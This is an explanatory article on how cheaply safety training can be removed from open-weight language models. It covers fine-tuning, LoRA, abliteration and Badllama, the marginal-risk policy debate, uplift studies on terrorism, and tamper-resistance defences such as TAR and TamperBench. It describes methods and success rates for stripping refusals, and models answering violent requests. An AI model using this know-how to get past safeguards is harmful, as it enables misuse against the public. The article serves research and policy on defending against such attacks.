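# Cheap refusal removal and the debate over releasing open-weight AI models

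## How safety training proved cheap to remove, 2023 to 2024

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run, alter and pass on. Meta's Llama models are the best-known early examples. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, stays on its developer's computers, and people can use it only through the developer's service. The developer can therefore screen what goes in and what comes out, and can cut off users who abuse the service. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses these controls, because anyone can then run a copy on a machine the developer cannot monitor. The developer also cannot undo the release, because deleting the original does not affect the copies.

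Developers usually train open-weight chat models to refuse harmful requests, but people who download the models can remove the refusals for very little money. A handful of experiments showed this in 2023 and 2024, and much of the debate over releasing weights starts from their results.

A chat model is trained in two stages. In the first, it learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing and picks up most of its knowledge and skill, including harmful knowledge. The second, much smaller stage turns it into an assistant, and the part that teaches it to refuse harmful requests is called safety training. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the models that most of the early experiments used, describes three steps: training on examples of safe answers to hostile prompts, reinforcement learning guided by a second model that scores safety, and training on the more cautious answers the model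 gives when its instructions stress safety. Researchers measure the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines, and the attack success rate, which is the share it answers after someone has tried to defeat its safeguards.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small set of chosen examples. Companies use it to adapt models to their own work, and being able to do this is a large part of the appeal of open weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes fine-tuning cheaper by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on, which other people can download and attach to their own copies of the model. Developers can use the same tools to teach a model tax law or to train it to stop refusing requests.

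### The fine-tuning experiments of October 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples of harmful requests with harmful answers. They then gave each model 330 new requests covering uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The share of replies graded 5 rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50% for Llama. With fifty examples, Llama's share reached 80%. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten examples cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service.

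Fine-tuning without harmful intent also weakened the safeguards. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, a popular set of everyday instructions, the share of responses graded most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama.

Both sides of the release debate can use this paper, since half of it concerns a closed model. It states that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones, and it calls for research into safety mechanisms that are hard to remove, not for keeping weights closed. It also reports that adding 100 safety examples to a training set of 100 harmful ones cut the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that received the worst grade from 91.8% to 23.0%. OpenAI can impose a step like that on every customer, but nobody can impose it on a person training a downloaded model. A brief from Stanford's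 institute for human-centred AI (HAI), *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, presented the findings to policymakers in January 2024.

A second group, working with the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, focused on open-weight models. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200. The refusal rate on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions, fell from 99.03% to 2.11%, and to zero when the model had three tries at each request. Because AdvBench is repetitive and covers little of the most serious misuse, they also wrote 783 requests in seven categories and paid three contractors to judge the replies without knowing which model had produced them. BadLlama complied with 99.5% of requests in most categories and with 90% of those for hate speech. It scored slightly lower than the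 original model on most tests of general ability.

Gade and colleagues compared their $200 with the cost of training the model, which they estimated at about $553,000 for the 368,640 hours of chip time (GPU-hours) Meta had used. By then, developers had published versions of Llama 2 without guardrails, and the one tested alongside BadLlama refused 13% of the AdvBench instructions. Gade and colleagues kept their own weights, data and method private. They concluded that safety fine-tuning "cannot be considered an effective defense" against misuse, and urged developers to assess the risks of fine-tuning before releasing weights. Three of them had gone further in an earlier blog post, *unRLHF* (Gade, Ladish and Lermen, 2023), which presented the cheap removal of refusals as a case against open-sourcing model weights at all.

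The $200 was also enough to undo safety training in a model five times the size. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used a single GPU to fine-tune all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat. The largest was the most capable open-weight model at its release. Fine-tuning reduced its refusal rate on the 783-question set from 95% to 0.6%. On AdvBench, the fine-tuned model refused 5 of 520 requests. Its scores on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning each rose by a percentage point, too little to count as a change.

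Lermen and colleagues wrote that public weights make some kinds of research possible and that the models of the day posed a limited risk of misuse. They were concerned about later models, because a developer cannot recall a released model that turns out to be dangerous. They asked developers to test what fine-tuning can do to a model before deciding whether to release it.

### Abliteration

Abliteration edits a model's weights, without further training, to suppress the internal signal that leads it to refuse. The result is an ordinary model file that performs much as before but rarely refuses a request.

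The method is based on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which identified one signal that governed refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Suppressing the signal stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga. Altering a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5 in computing.

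On HarmBench, another standard set of harmful requests, the altered versions of three Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba answered between 78% and 84% of requests, up from under 10%. The altered Llama 2 70B model answered 62.9% without a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message, but only 4.4% with Meta's default one. Whoever holds the weights also chooses the system prompt, so the higher figure is the relevant one for decisions about release. Scores for knowledge and mathematics barely changed in most models. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family.

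The fall in price from $200 to $5 mattered less for policy than the fall in the data and skill required. The attackers of 2023 needed a stock of harmful answers to train on and some competence at training, and abliteration requires neither. It also has to succeed only once per model, because one person can publish the altered copy and everyone else can download it with no skill at all. LoRA add-ons could already be shared this way, but abliteration made the work easier for the person who does it. Counting the people who could remove a model's safety training themselves is therefore the wrong way to estimate risk, because it leaves out everyone who could download an altered copy.

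Arditi and colleagues nonetheless thought that their method "does not substantially alter the risk profile of open sourcing models", because fine-tuning could already remove safety training. In the same discussion, they called existing safety techniques insufficient to prevent misuse of open models. The two statements are consistent, since a $5 method of removing safeguards adds little risk when a $200 method already exists.

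*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) complicated the earlier account of refusal as a single signal. It compared eleven kinds of refusal and found a distinct signal for each, along with a core that they share. Someone may therefore be able to remove one kind of refusal and keep others.

### From hours to minutes

*Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024), which began as a four-week project for an AI alignment course, repeated the Palisade experiments on Llama 3, Meta's next generation of models. With ordinary fine-tuning methods, removing the refusals from Llama 3 8B took five minutes on one GPU and cost less than $0.50. The 70B model took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50, and a faster method cut the time to 30 minutes. On a free online service, the 8B model took half an hour. The output was an add-on of under 100 megabytes that immediately removes the refusals from any copy of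 the model.

After the 45-minute treatment, the 70B model answered 96% of HarmBench's requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, up from 7%, and all of those about cybercrime, up from 39%. Volkov reported minimal loss of general ability, which holds for most of the tests, but the score on school-level mathematics problems fell from 91.6% to 87.0%. Volkov wrote in the paper's summary that extensive safety training is "easily subverted when an attacker has access to model weights". The paper also noted that a good version of Llama 3 70B stripped of its safety training had appeared in public 20 days after Meta's release.

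Meta reports 6.4 million GPU-hours for the main training of Llama 3 70B. Volkov removed the model's refusals in 45 minutes on one GPU, or 0.75 GPU-hours, so the main training took about 8.5 million times as much GPU time. The gap would be wider on equal hardware, because Meta used a newer and faster chip than the one Volkov names. The 45 minutes do not include the labour of assembling about 5,000 training examples, which Volkov took from earlier work.

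The ratio compares removal with the main training run, not with the safety training, for which Meta gives no separate figure in GPU-hours. It measures how much ability a person gets for free with the download. Without open weights to start from, someone who wanted an equally capable model without refusals would have to pay for the 6.4 million GPU-hours.

Volkov also traced the fall in computing time for models of roughly equal ability, from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The 2022 figure deserves less weight because nobody measured it directly. It is scaled up from the time needed for a different job, teaching a small early Llama model to follow instructions. Part of the decline also comes from models shrinking, since by 2024 an 8-billion-parameter model matched the knowledge scores of a 65-billion-parameter one from the first Llama generation. The downward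 trend is hardly in doubt, though, and with the price already at $2.50, a further fall changes little.

### Larger models and side effects

These experiments stopped at 72 billion parameters. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) tested abliteration on 24 models from ten developers, the largest being Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters. The whole study took about 600 GPU-hours. The authors, who work at the security firm Cracken AI, wanted a model that would help with authorised hacking while still refusing other things. Kimi K2's refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7% on their own test set, but only from 88% to 51% on a compilation of public test sets. This suggests that the edit worked best on requests like those they had designed it around.

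Model size did not predict how far refusal rates fell. Qwen3-8B's rate fell by up to 39 points, the larger Qwen3-14B's fell by 1.4, and that of Mistral Large, at 123 billion parameters, did not change. The kind of safety training was a better predictor. Even the models that resisted cannot be called safe, because Hadetskyi and colleagues tested only one method within set limits. They say that other tools can break the models that resisted theirs, though these tools remove refusals in every subject. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared four recent model families with their predecessors and found that abliteration had not become uniformly harder.

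Like security testers, people who use models for court work have a legitimate reason to remove refusals. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) studies models that refuse to discuss, or leave out, details of crimes that court work requires. Abliteration ended the needless refusals on a standard test. It also raised the attack success rate on harmful requests from 14.5% to 55.5%, while another copy of the same model, already in circulation with its refusals removed, reached 82.5%. Careful editing can evidently keep more of the safeguard, though even the careful edit removed much of it.

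Abliteration also changes behaviour unrelated to refusal. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had original and abliterated versions of two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3, predict whether 60 Warsaw-listed shares would rise or fall each week, for 21,600 decisions in all. The originals never refused the task, yet the abliterated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. Stated confidence went down slightly in Gemma and up in Qwen. The study has one author and tested one task in one language, using altered models from one supplier, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings.

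The shift in optimism qualifies the claim in earlier papers that stripping out safety training leaves a model's abilities intact. Those papers relied mainly on exam-style tests, which would not detect such a shift. This is a practical warning for businesses that build on a stripped model, but it offers little protection against misuse, since a model that is more optimistic about share prices can still write malicious code.

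### The durability argument

Writers who cite these experiments against open release are usually making some version of the following argument.

1. Anyone who has a model's weights can alter them.
2. Removing the refusals costs almost nothing and leaves the model's abilities largely intact.
3. Release is permanent.
4. Therefore developers and regulators should judge a release as if the refusals were absent.

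Anyone can alter the weights of an open-weight model because the weights are public, so no experiment was needed to show this. Licences do not prevent it. Meta's terms for Llama 3 forbid weapons development and the creation of malware, but they restrain only people who respect them or fear a lawsuit. Release is also permanent because people can keep and share copies of the files, and researchers assumed this in their experiments.

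The experiments show convincingly that safety training was cheap to remove. Several teams did it by different methods, on models from several companies, for between $0 and $200. But the experiments tested only the safety training developers were using at the time, none of which was designed to survive deliberate alteration, so they don't rule out that tamper-resistant training might do better.

The conclusion holds only for people who set out to misuse a model, since they will remove its refusals or download a copy from which someone else has removed them. Most users run a model as released, and for them the refusals still work, although fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken them, as Qi and colleagues found.

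The experiments measured willingness to answer. They did not test whether a model without refusals is dangerous, and that claim is not part of the argument. Several counted refusals by searching the replies for stock phrases of apology. Volkov warns that the attack success rate "measures an attempt to reply, not the quality of reply", and that a model could score highly while producing gibberish. Qi and colleagues describe their own measure of harm as "somewhat conceptual" and leave its realism and magnitude to later work. *BadLlama* came closest to testing usefulness, with one person rating the replies on a three-point scale, but Gade and colleagues still concluded that the extent of harm Llama 2 could cause was unknown. Nobody tried to carry out what a model had described, or measured how much it added to what a search engine would have found, which is known as marginal risk. A refusal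 rate gives a scam email that the user could have written unaided the same weight as instructions for making anthrax, whether or not those instructions would work.

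## The reply from marginal risk, and how it has been tested

Supporters of open release answer the durability argument by asking how much a stripped model adds to the help people can already get. Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, gave a blunt version of this answer at the US Senate's AI forum on 13 September 2023, a few weeks before researchers published the first experiments on Llama 2. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, said there that his team had removed Llama 2's safety controls with $800 and a few hours of work, and that the model had then given instructions for developing a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find that information on the internet.

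Harris and Zuckerberg had the exchange in a closed session, and Zakrzewski, Lima and DiMolfetta (2023) reported it for the Washington Post, based on two anonymous sources. Two senators later recalled that the dispute was about anthrax and that Zuckerberg had pointed to YouTube. Harris objected that guides to making anthrax do not come up there, and that Llama 2 would give more detail in any case. Neither man showed, in any of these accounts, that the model's instructions would work or that a search would find equally good ones.

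### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) stated Zuckerberg's point more carefully in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They define marginal risk as how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or existing technologies such as web search. They accept that users can remove safety training by fine-tuning and that developers cannot recall a released model. The 25 authors include staff of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which publish or host open models, and a larger number of academics.

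Their framework has six steps, which an analyst works through for one kind of misuse at a time:

1. Identify the threat: who would carry out the misuse, how, and with what resources. A lone hacker and a state agency work differently.
2. Establish how much of the harm already happens without open models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add, given that risk and those defences. A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds nothing.
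5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk, including with AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how fast models will improve.

The answer at the fourth step depends on whether an analyst compares the open model with a search engine or with a closed model. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the closed model is safe.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applied its marginal-risk framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and judged six of them incomplete. According to the paper, this did not make the studies wrong, but they could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk. The finding also does not show that the risk was low.

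They reached opposite conclusions in their own two analyses. For software that finds security flaws automatically, they judged the marginal risk low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models. This judgement applied to the models of early 2024, and they expected the risk to change as models improved. For sexual images of people made without their consent, they judged the marginal risk considerable, because users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, non-experts can use it far more easily than Photoshop, and the guardrails are easy to get around. Weak safeguards contribute to the high marginal risk in this case, so the framework does not automatically favour release.

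The marginal risk framework does not settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it provides no way to weigh risks against benefits and does not cover unforeseen dangers.

### The US government's position in 2024

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, used the same approach to advise the president in its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*. President Biden had ordered the study in October 2023, and the agency received 332 public comments.

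NTIA assumed that hostile users could fine-tune safeguards away and pass the model on, "ultimately limiting the value of mitigation techniques". It defined a dual-use model as one with abilities that pose a serious risk to security or public health, even if technical safeguards kept users from those abilities. On this point, US policy already followed the durability argument by judging models as if they had no refusals.

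NTIA nonetheless advised the government not to restrict the release of weights "at this time". It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. Part of the difficulty was that it counted a risk as marginal only if the risk met three conditions. The risk had to be greater than that from closed models, greater than that from other technologies, including search engines and smaller AI models, and added by future releases beyond the risk from weights already in circulation. The agency said that the evidence available at the time could hardly establish all three.

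NTIA also expected restrictions to hinder outside scrutiny and safety research, and perhaps to push investment and talent abroad, while the risks would persist if other countries kept releasing weights. But people who make the marginal-risk argument often need NTIA's caveat that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to release one more.

NTIA wanted the government to watch for specific dangers and be ready to act on them, rather than impose restrictions. It recommended research, audits and disclosures (compulsory ones if appropriate), and a set of risk indicators with thresholds for action. It also wanted officials to measure how long open models take to match the leading closed ones, because what closed models can do now is an early sign of what people will soon be able to download. Commenters gave NTIA estimates ranging from about six months to a year and a half.

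NTIA admitted that this plan has a timing problem. Evidence that would justify restricting a model might appear only after its release, when nobody can recall the weights. Monitoring open models alone would therefore come too late, so the plan depends heavily on testing the closed models that precede them.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how durability and marginal risk are related. Suppose attackers who have only a search engine succeed in 2% of attempts, and attackers who also have a newly released model with its refusals removed succeed in 3%. If nothing else gives the same help, the release adds one percentage point, so 30 of every 1,000 attempts succeed instead of 20. Now suppose attackers can already download an earlier open model that raises their success rate to 2.9%. The new release then adds a tenth of a percentage point, or one more success per 1,000 attempts.

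The refusals are equally easy to remove in both cases. A durability test would show whether attackers can reach the full 3% with the new model, but estimating marginal risk also requires knowing what they would have achieved without it. A safeguard that nobody could remove from the new model would prevent ten successful attacks per 1,000 attempts in the first case and one in the second. How easily a safeguard can be removed therefore matters most when a model is far more capable than anything attackers can already obtain. OpenAI made this kind of comparison before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025.

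The example also shows a problem with judging each release separately. If ten developers in turn release models that each add a tenth of a percentage point, attackers' success rate reaches 3%, although every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. The severity of the harm matters too, since an increase of a tenth of a point is far more serious for a pandemic than for a phishing email. The calculation also assumes a fixed number of attempts. If an easy tool tempts more people to try, the number of successful attacks can rise even when the success rate does not.

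### What the uplift tests found

Real figures for such a calculation have to come from comparing what people can do with and without a model. Two studies made this comparison in early 2024. Mouton and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, ran a red-team exercise in which participants played the role of attackers planning a biological attack, and Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI ran a related experiment. According to Kapoor and colleagues, both studies found that language models did not significantly increase access to the necessary information compared with the internet alone.

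Those results supported Zuckerberg's reply when they appeared, but later models have far surpassed the ones they concern. Kapoor and colleagues also argued that information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack, and that later stages may be better places to stop one. That argument does not depend on the model's age. RAND has since studied human uplift in cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) recommends that regulators require developers to report how much uplift their models could provide.

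*AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), from the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, announced the results of a July 2026 pilot benchmark that tested the search-engine objection. The non-profit's researchers graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models (23 open-weight and four closed) to requests for help with terrorism. About a third of the responses gave usable uplift, meaning help beyond what a web search easily finds.

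As a baseline, the researchers had an AI agent run equivalent web searches to gather what a competent person could find in a comparable time. They then graded the difference between that material and the model's answer. Fifteen of the 27 models produced at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public sources. Nine gave technically accurate content that someone could act on.

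The models refused 57% of requests outright. In another 15% of responses, they opened with a refusal or warning and then supplied the content, so counting refusal phrases would have scored those responses as safe. Compliance rose from 17% when the researchers declared harmful intent to 42% when they presented the same request as research. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons, edged weapons or getting firearms.

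Two of the 27 were abliterated models that other people had made and posted for download. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests, but these rates, like those in the earlier removal experiments, measure willingness rather than uplift. The two models cannot account for the main result. If each model gave a similar number of responses, these two supplied about 7% of the total, so more than a quarter of the responses from the other 25 models must have given usable uplift. At least 13 of the 15 models that went beyond public sources still had their original safety training.

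That finding counts against Zuckerberg's reply, because some models gave attackers more help than a search engine would. It also suggests that abliteration matters somewhat less, since many of those models helped without anyone removing their refusals.

Tech Against Terrorism calls its figures a conservative floor. The pilot covered 26 of about 150 kinds of misuse, in English and in text only. Each request was a single prompt, whereas a real user could rephrase or persist after a refusal. These limits probably make the models look less willing than they are. The uplift figures are not a floor in the same way, because if the search agent missed material that a determined person would have found, the pilot overstated what the models added. The count of 15 also uses a low threshold, since a model needed only one such answer among roughly 90 to be included. The researchers graded text and did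 not test whether a person with the answers would get further with an attack than a person with the search results.

### Whether terrorists would gain much

Even a model that gives more help than a search engine may make little difference to terrorism. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, argue that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient but does not transform the threat. They accept that it speeds up propaganda and research on targets, but find little evidence that it has given terrorists abilities they lacked. Chemical, biological and radiological weapons still take great skill to make and use. Al-Qaeda put significant resources into them in the 1990s and early 2000s but has yet to demonstrate a serious operational capability.

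They also note that terrorists have tended to prefer tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA set off bombs with a Swiss pocket timer made to remind motorists about their parking meters. Glazzard and colleagues add that spending money and attention on hypothetical catastrophes takes them away from other counterterrorism work, and they cite the fears about weapons of mass destruction that preceded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Other terrorism researchers hold similar views. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, expect only a moderate effect on the more likely scenarios but warn that small efficiencies can compound.

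Adam Hadley, the executive director of Tech Against Terrorism, agrees with nearly all of Glazzard and colleagues' reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if terrorists want tools that are cheap, simple, adaptable and hard to detect, a model with its refusals removed, running on a private computer, suits them very well. It requires no account, and no company can log its use or withdraw it. Hadley also thinks the search-engine objection rests on the mistaken assumption that a single piece of information is decisive. Over a long conversation, a model can correct mistakes, settle doubts and encourage someone who is drifting towards violence.

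Hadley's reply is persuasive about whether terrorists would adopt stripped models, but weaker on how much they would gain from them. The smaller models that run cheaply at home are less capable, and the largest open models, as he acknowledges, need more hardware than an individual is likely to own. Tech Against Terrorism has counted over 30 publicly known plots and attacks in which AI gave someone practical help, and links them to more than 70 deaths. These cases show that attackers use AI, but not how many of the attacks would have failed without it or how many involved a stripped model.

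### The comparison with closed models

Defenders of open release also point out that closed models answer harmful requests. Jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, work on closed models too, and Qi and colleagues had undone GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training through OpenAI's own service. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, whether a model was open or closed did not predict which models were safest. Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, ranked best, though the pilot tested only four closed models.

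Tests of hosted chatbots suggest the same thing. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported on a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, whose researchers posed as people planning violent attacks. Eight of ten leading chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in all of them and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged the user in 76%. Some of this help would not count as marginal risk, since the campus maps ChatGPT provided, for example, are easy to find elsewhere.

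A company that hosts its model can change it for everyone who uses the service. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models. Rankings of models as released also don't cover copies whose refusals someone has removed. Falcon3's good result does not carry over to an abliterated copy, and the two abliterated models in the pilot ranked near the bottom, along with two models from the French company Mistral.

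The relevant comparison for a release decision is between a closed model with all its monitoring and an open model with its refusals removed. NTIA wrote in 2024 that researchers had a limited understanding of how well different safeguards work, and that those available to closed models might prove to add significant protection. Any such advantage lasts only until an open model matches the closed one in ability, because an attacker whom the closed service turns away can then use a copy of the open model with its refusals removed.

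## Attempts to make safeguards last, August 2024 to 2026

Some researchers and developers have responded to cheap refusal removal by trying to build safeguards that survive deliberate changes to a model's weights. Others assume that someone will remove the safeguards, so they test what the model can do without them before releasing it.

### TAR and the idea of rehearsing attacks

Tamper-resistant training is training meant to keep a safeguard working after someone alters the weights. In August 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced a prominent method, TAR (short for tampering attack resistance), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and puts it through between 100 and 750 rounds of further training. In each round, the developer:

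1. fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful material, as an attacker would;
2. measures how harmful the copy has become;
3. adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less, while keeping its handling of harmless text close to what it was.

In mathematical terms, the training looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × average of H(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × R(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a rehearsed attack, and the average runs over several kinds of attack. H is high when the attacked model is harmful, R is high when the model has lost ordinary ability, and the two λs set the balance between them.

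When Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model to make the attacker's error as large as possible, it learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. Training the model to be as uncertain as possible about harmful material disrupted the whole attack.

"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" applied TAR to two safeguards on Llama 3 8B. The first suppressed knowledge related to weapons. The test was WMDP, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. The unprotected model scored 70.5% on the biosecurity questions. The TAR model scored 28.1% before any attack and averaged 35.2% after 26 fine-tuning attacks, while the best rival defence averaged 61.3% after the attacks. TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated questions, by an average of 10.6 percentage points across biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity.

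TAR did much less to protect the second safeguard, refusal. After fine-tuning attacks, the attack success rate averaged 63.9% for the TAR model and 72.5% for the model with ordinary safety training. TAR's best results were for suppressed knowledge, so they give little reason to think that refusals can last.

### The re-test of December 2024

Xiangyu Qi, the first author of the ten-example experiment of 2023, led a re-test of two defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024). The defences were TAR's knowledge safeguard and RepNoise, which scrambles a model's internal handling of harmful requests. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated that test with the same model, code, data and settings,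 but shuffled the training examples. RepNoise failed within a few random orders, and randomness alone could also defeat TAR. Slightly different training settings, or a small change to the format of the test questions, could also make the defences look far weaker.

Qi and colleagues examined a version of the TAR paper that claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The revised version cites their re-test and claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

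Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may still make attacks harder, but they want developers to state exactly what a defence can withstand. They point to the rating system for safes, in which a TL-15 rating certifies that a safe will hold for 15 minutes against an expert with common burglary tools. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike an opened safe, a model can be copied once its safeguards are removed.

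### Abliteration against the new defences

TAR and RepNoise were designed to resist fine-tuning, but abliteration involves none. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested whether abliteration would get past TAR and a newer defence, SEAM. Under SEAM, each fine-tuning step towards better harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. Abliteration takes no such steps, so it does not trigger this decline.

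Kuo and colleagues tried 96 variants of the edit on each version of Llama 3.1 8B and counted a request as answered if any variant produced a harmful answer. They also chose a single variant in advance, using separate questions, and measured how well it worked. The table gives attack success rates on BeaverTails, a public set of harmful questions.

| Version of the model | No attack | One chosen edit | Any of 96 edits |
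|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13% | not given | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 58% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 6% | 26% |

The middle column better indicates how a single published copy would behave. By that measure, TAR resisted the attack and SEAM did not. But TAR's apparent resistance depends heavily on how researchers grade the answers. In another experiment on the same model and benchmark, but with a different automated judge and different questions, Kuo and colleagues recorded abliteration success rates of 99% against the ordinary model, 98% against SEAM and 83% against TAR. The TAR model was also much less capable, scoring 47.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model.

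Kuo and colleagues then built a defence that simulates abliteration during training, as TAR does with fine-tuning. They report that it cuts the success of their attacks by 10% to 20%, although the drop was larger in some tests. On the small Gemma 3 1B, it reduced abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%, but it also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests from zero to 11%. On Llama 3.1 8B, it protected against fine-tuning only when they combined it with TAR.

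Other teams have reported larger gains against abliteration. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* lists one defence that cut attack success on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%, and another that cut it from 88.7% to 18% by planting decoy signals. Such defences may be much less useful if attackers switch to methods that do not depend on finding a particular refusal signal.

### TamperBench

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose their own attacks and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had added defences. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general test. They scored harm from 0 to 1, according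 to how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests.

Every model failed against at least one attack, and each model's worst score was above 0.74. The most damaging attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples combined with jailbreak prompts. One form of it scored highest on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning was close behind, at 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA. Abliteration was not among the nine attacks, so the ranking does not show how it compares.

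TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's score on the general test from about 45% to about 18%. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After careful tuning, one called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harm score in that test from 0.56 to 0.07. Booster might therefore help a business whose training data contains a little harmful material, but a deliberate attacker can use more harmful data and train for longer.

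### Are newer models harder to strip?

Ordinary safety training might also have become more durable over time. In November 2026, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* found no uniform increase in the difficulty of removing refusals. It tested five pairs of older and newer models, with two pairs from the Qwen family and one each from Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small. After removing refusals from both models in a pair, it compared how many of 972 harmful requests each still refused.

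With methods that target a refusal signal, the newer model's remaining refusal rate was between 1 percentage point lower and 37 points higher than its predecessor's. With a method that adjusts the weights more broadly, it was between 26 points lower and 34 points higher.

Only one of these changes, OLMo's increase under the signal-based methods, clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs. In Gemma, the increase came from requests for malicious code, and on public test sets the newer model kept fewer refusals than the older one. All the edits had the same limited search budget, so a high remaining refusal rate does not mean that an attacker who searched longer would fail.

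### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training leaves harmful knowledge in a model and teaches the model not to use it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to stop models from learning it. They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their stricter filter discarded every document that contained enough words from a list of suspect terms, removing 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. A more selective version used a small classifier in the final training stage to keep harmless documents that the word list had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

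O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text on the filtered subjects. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with defences added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the best of the added defences but did not bring back the filtered knowledge.

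Restoring missing knowledge to a model is harder than removing a refusal. A model that refuses a question about a pathogen may still contain the answer, and a small change to the weights can make the model give it. Abliteration adds no facts, so it cannot make a model answer correctly about something it never learned. For that, the attacker has to train the model on a large collection of accurate material.

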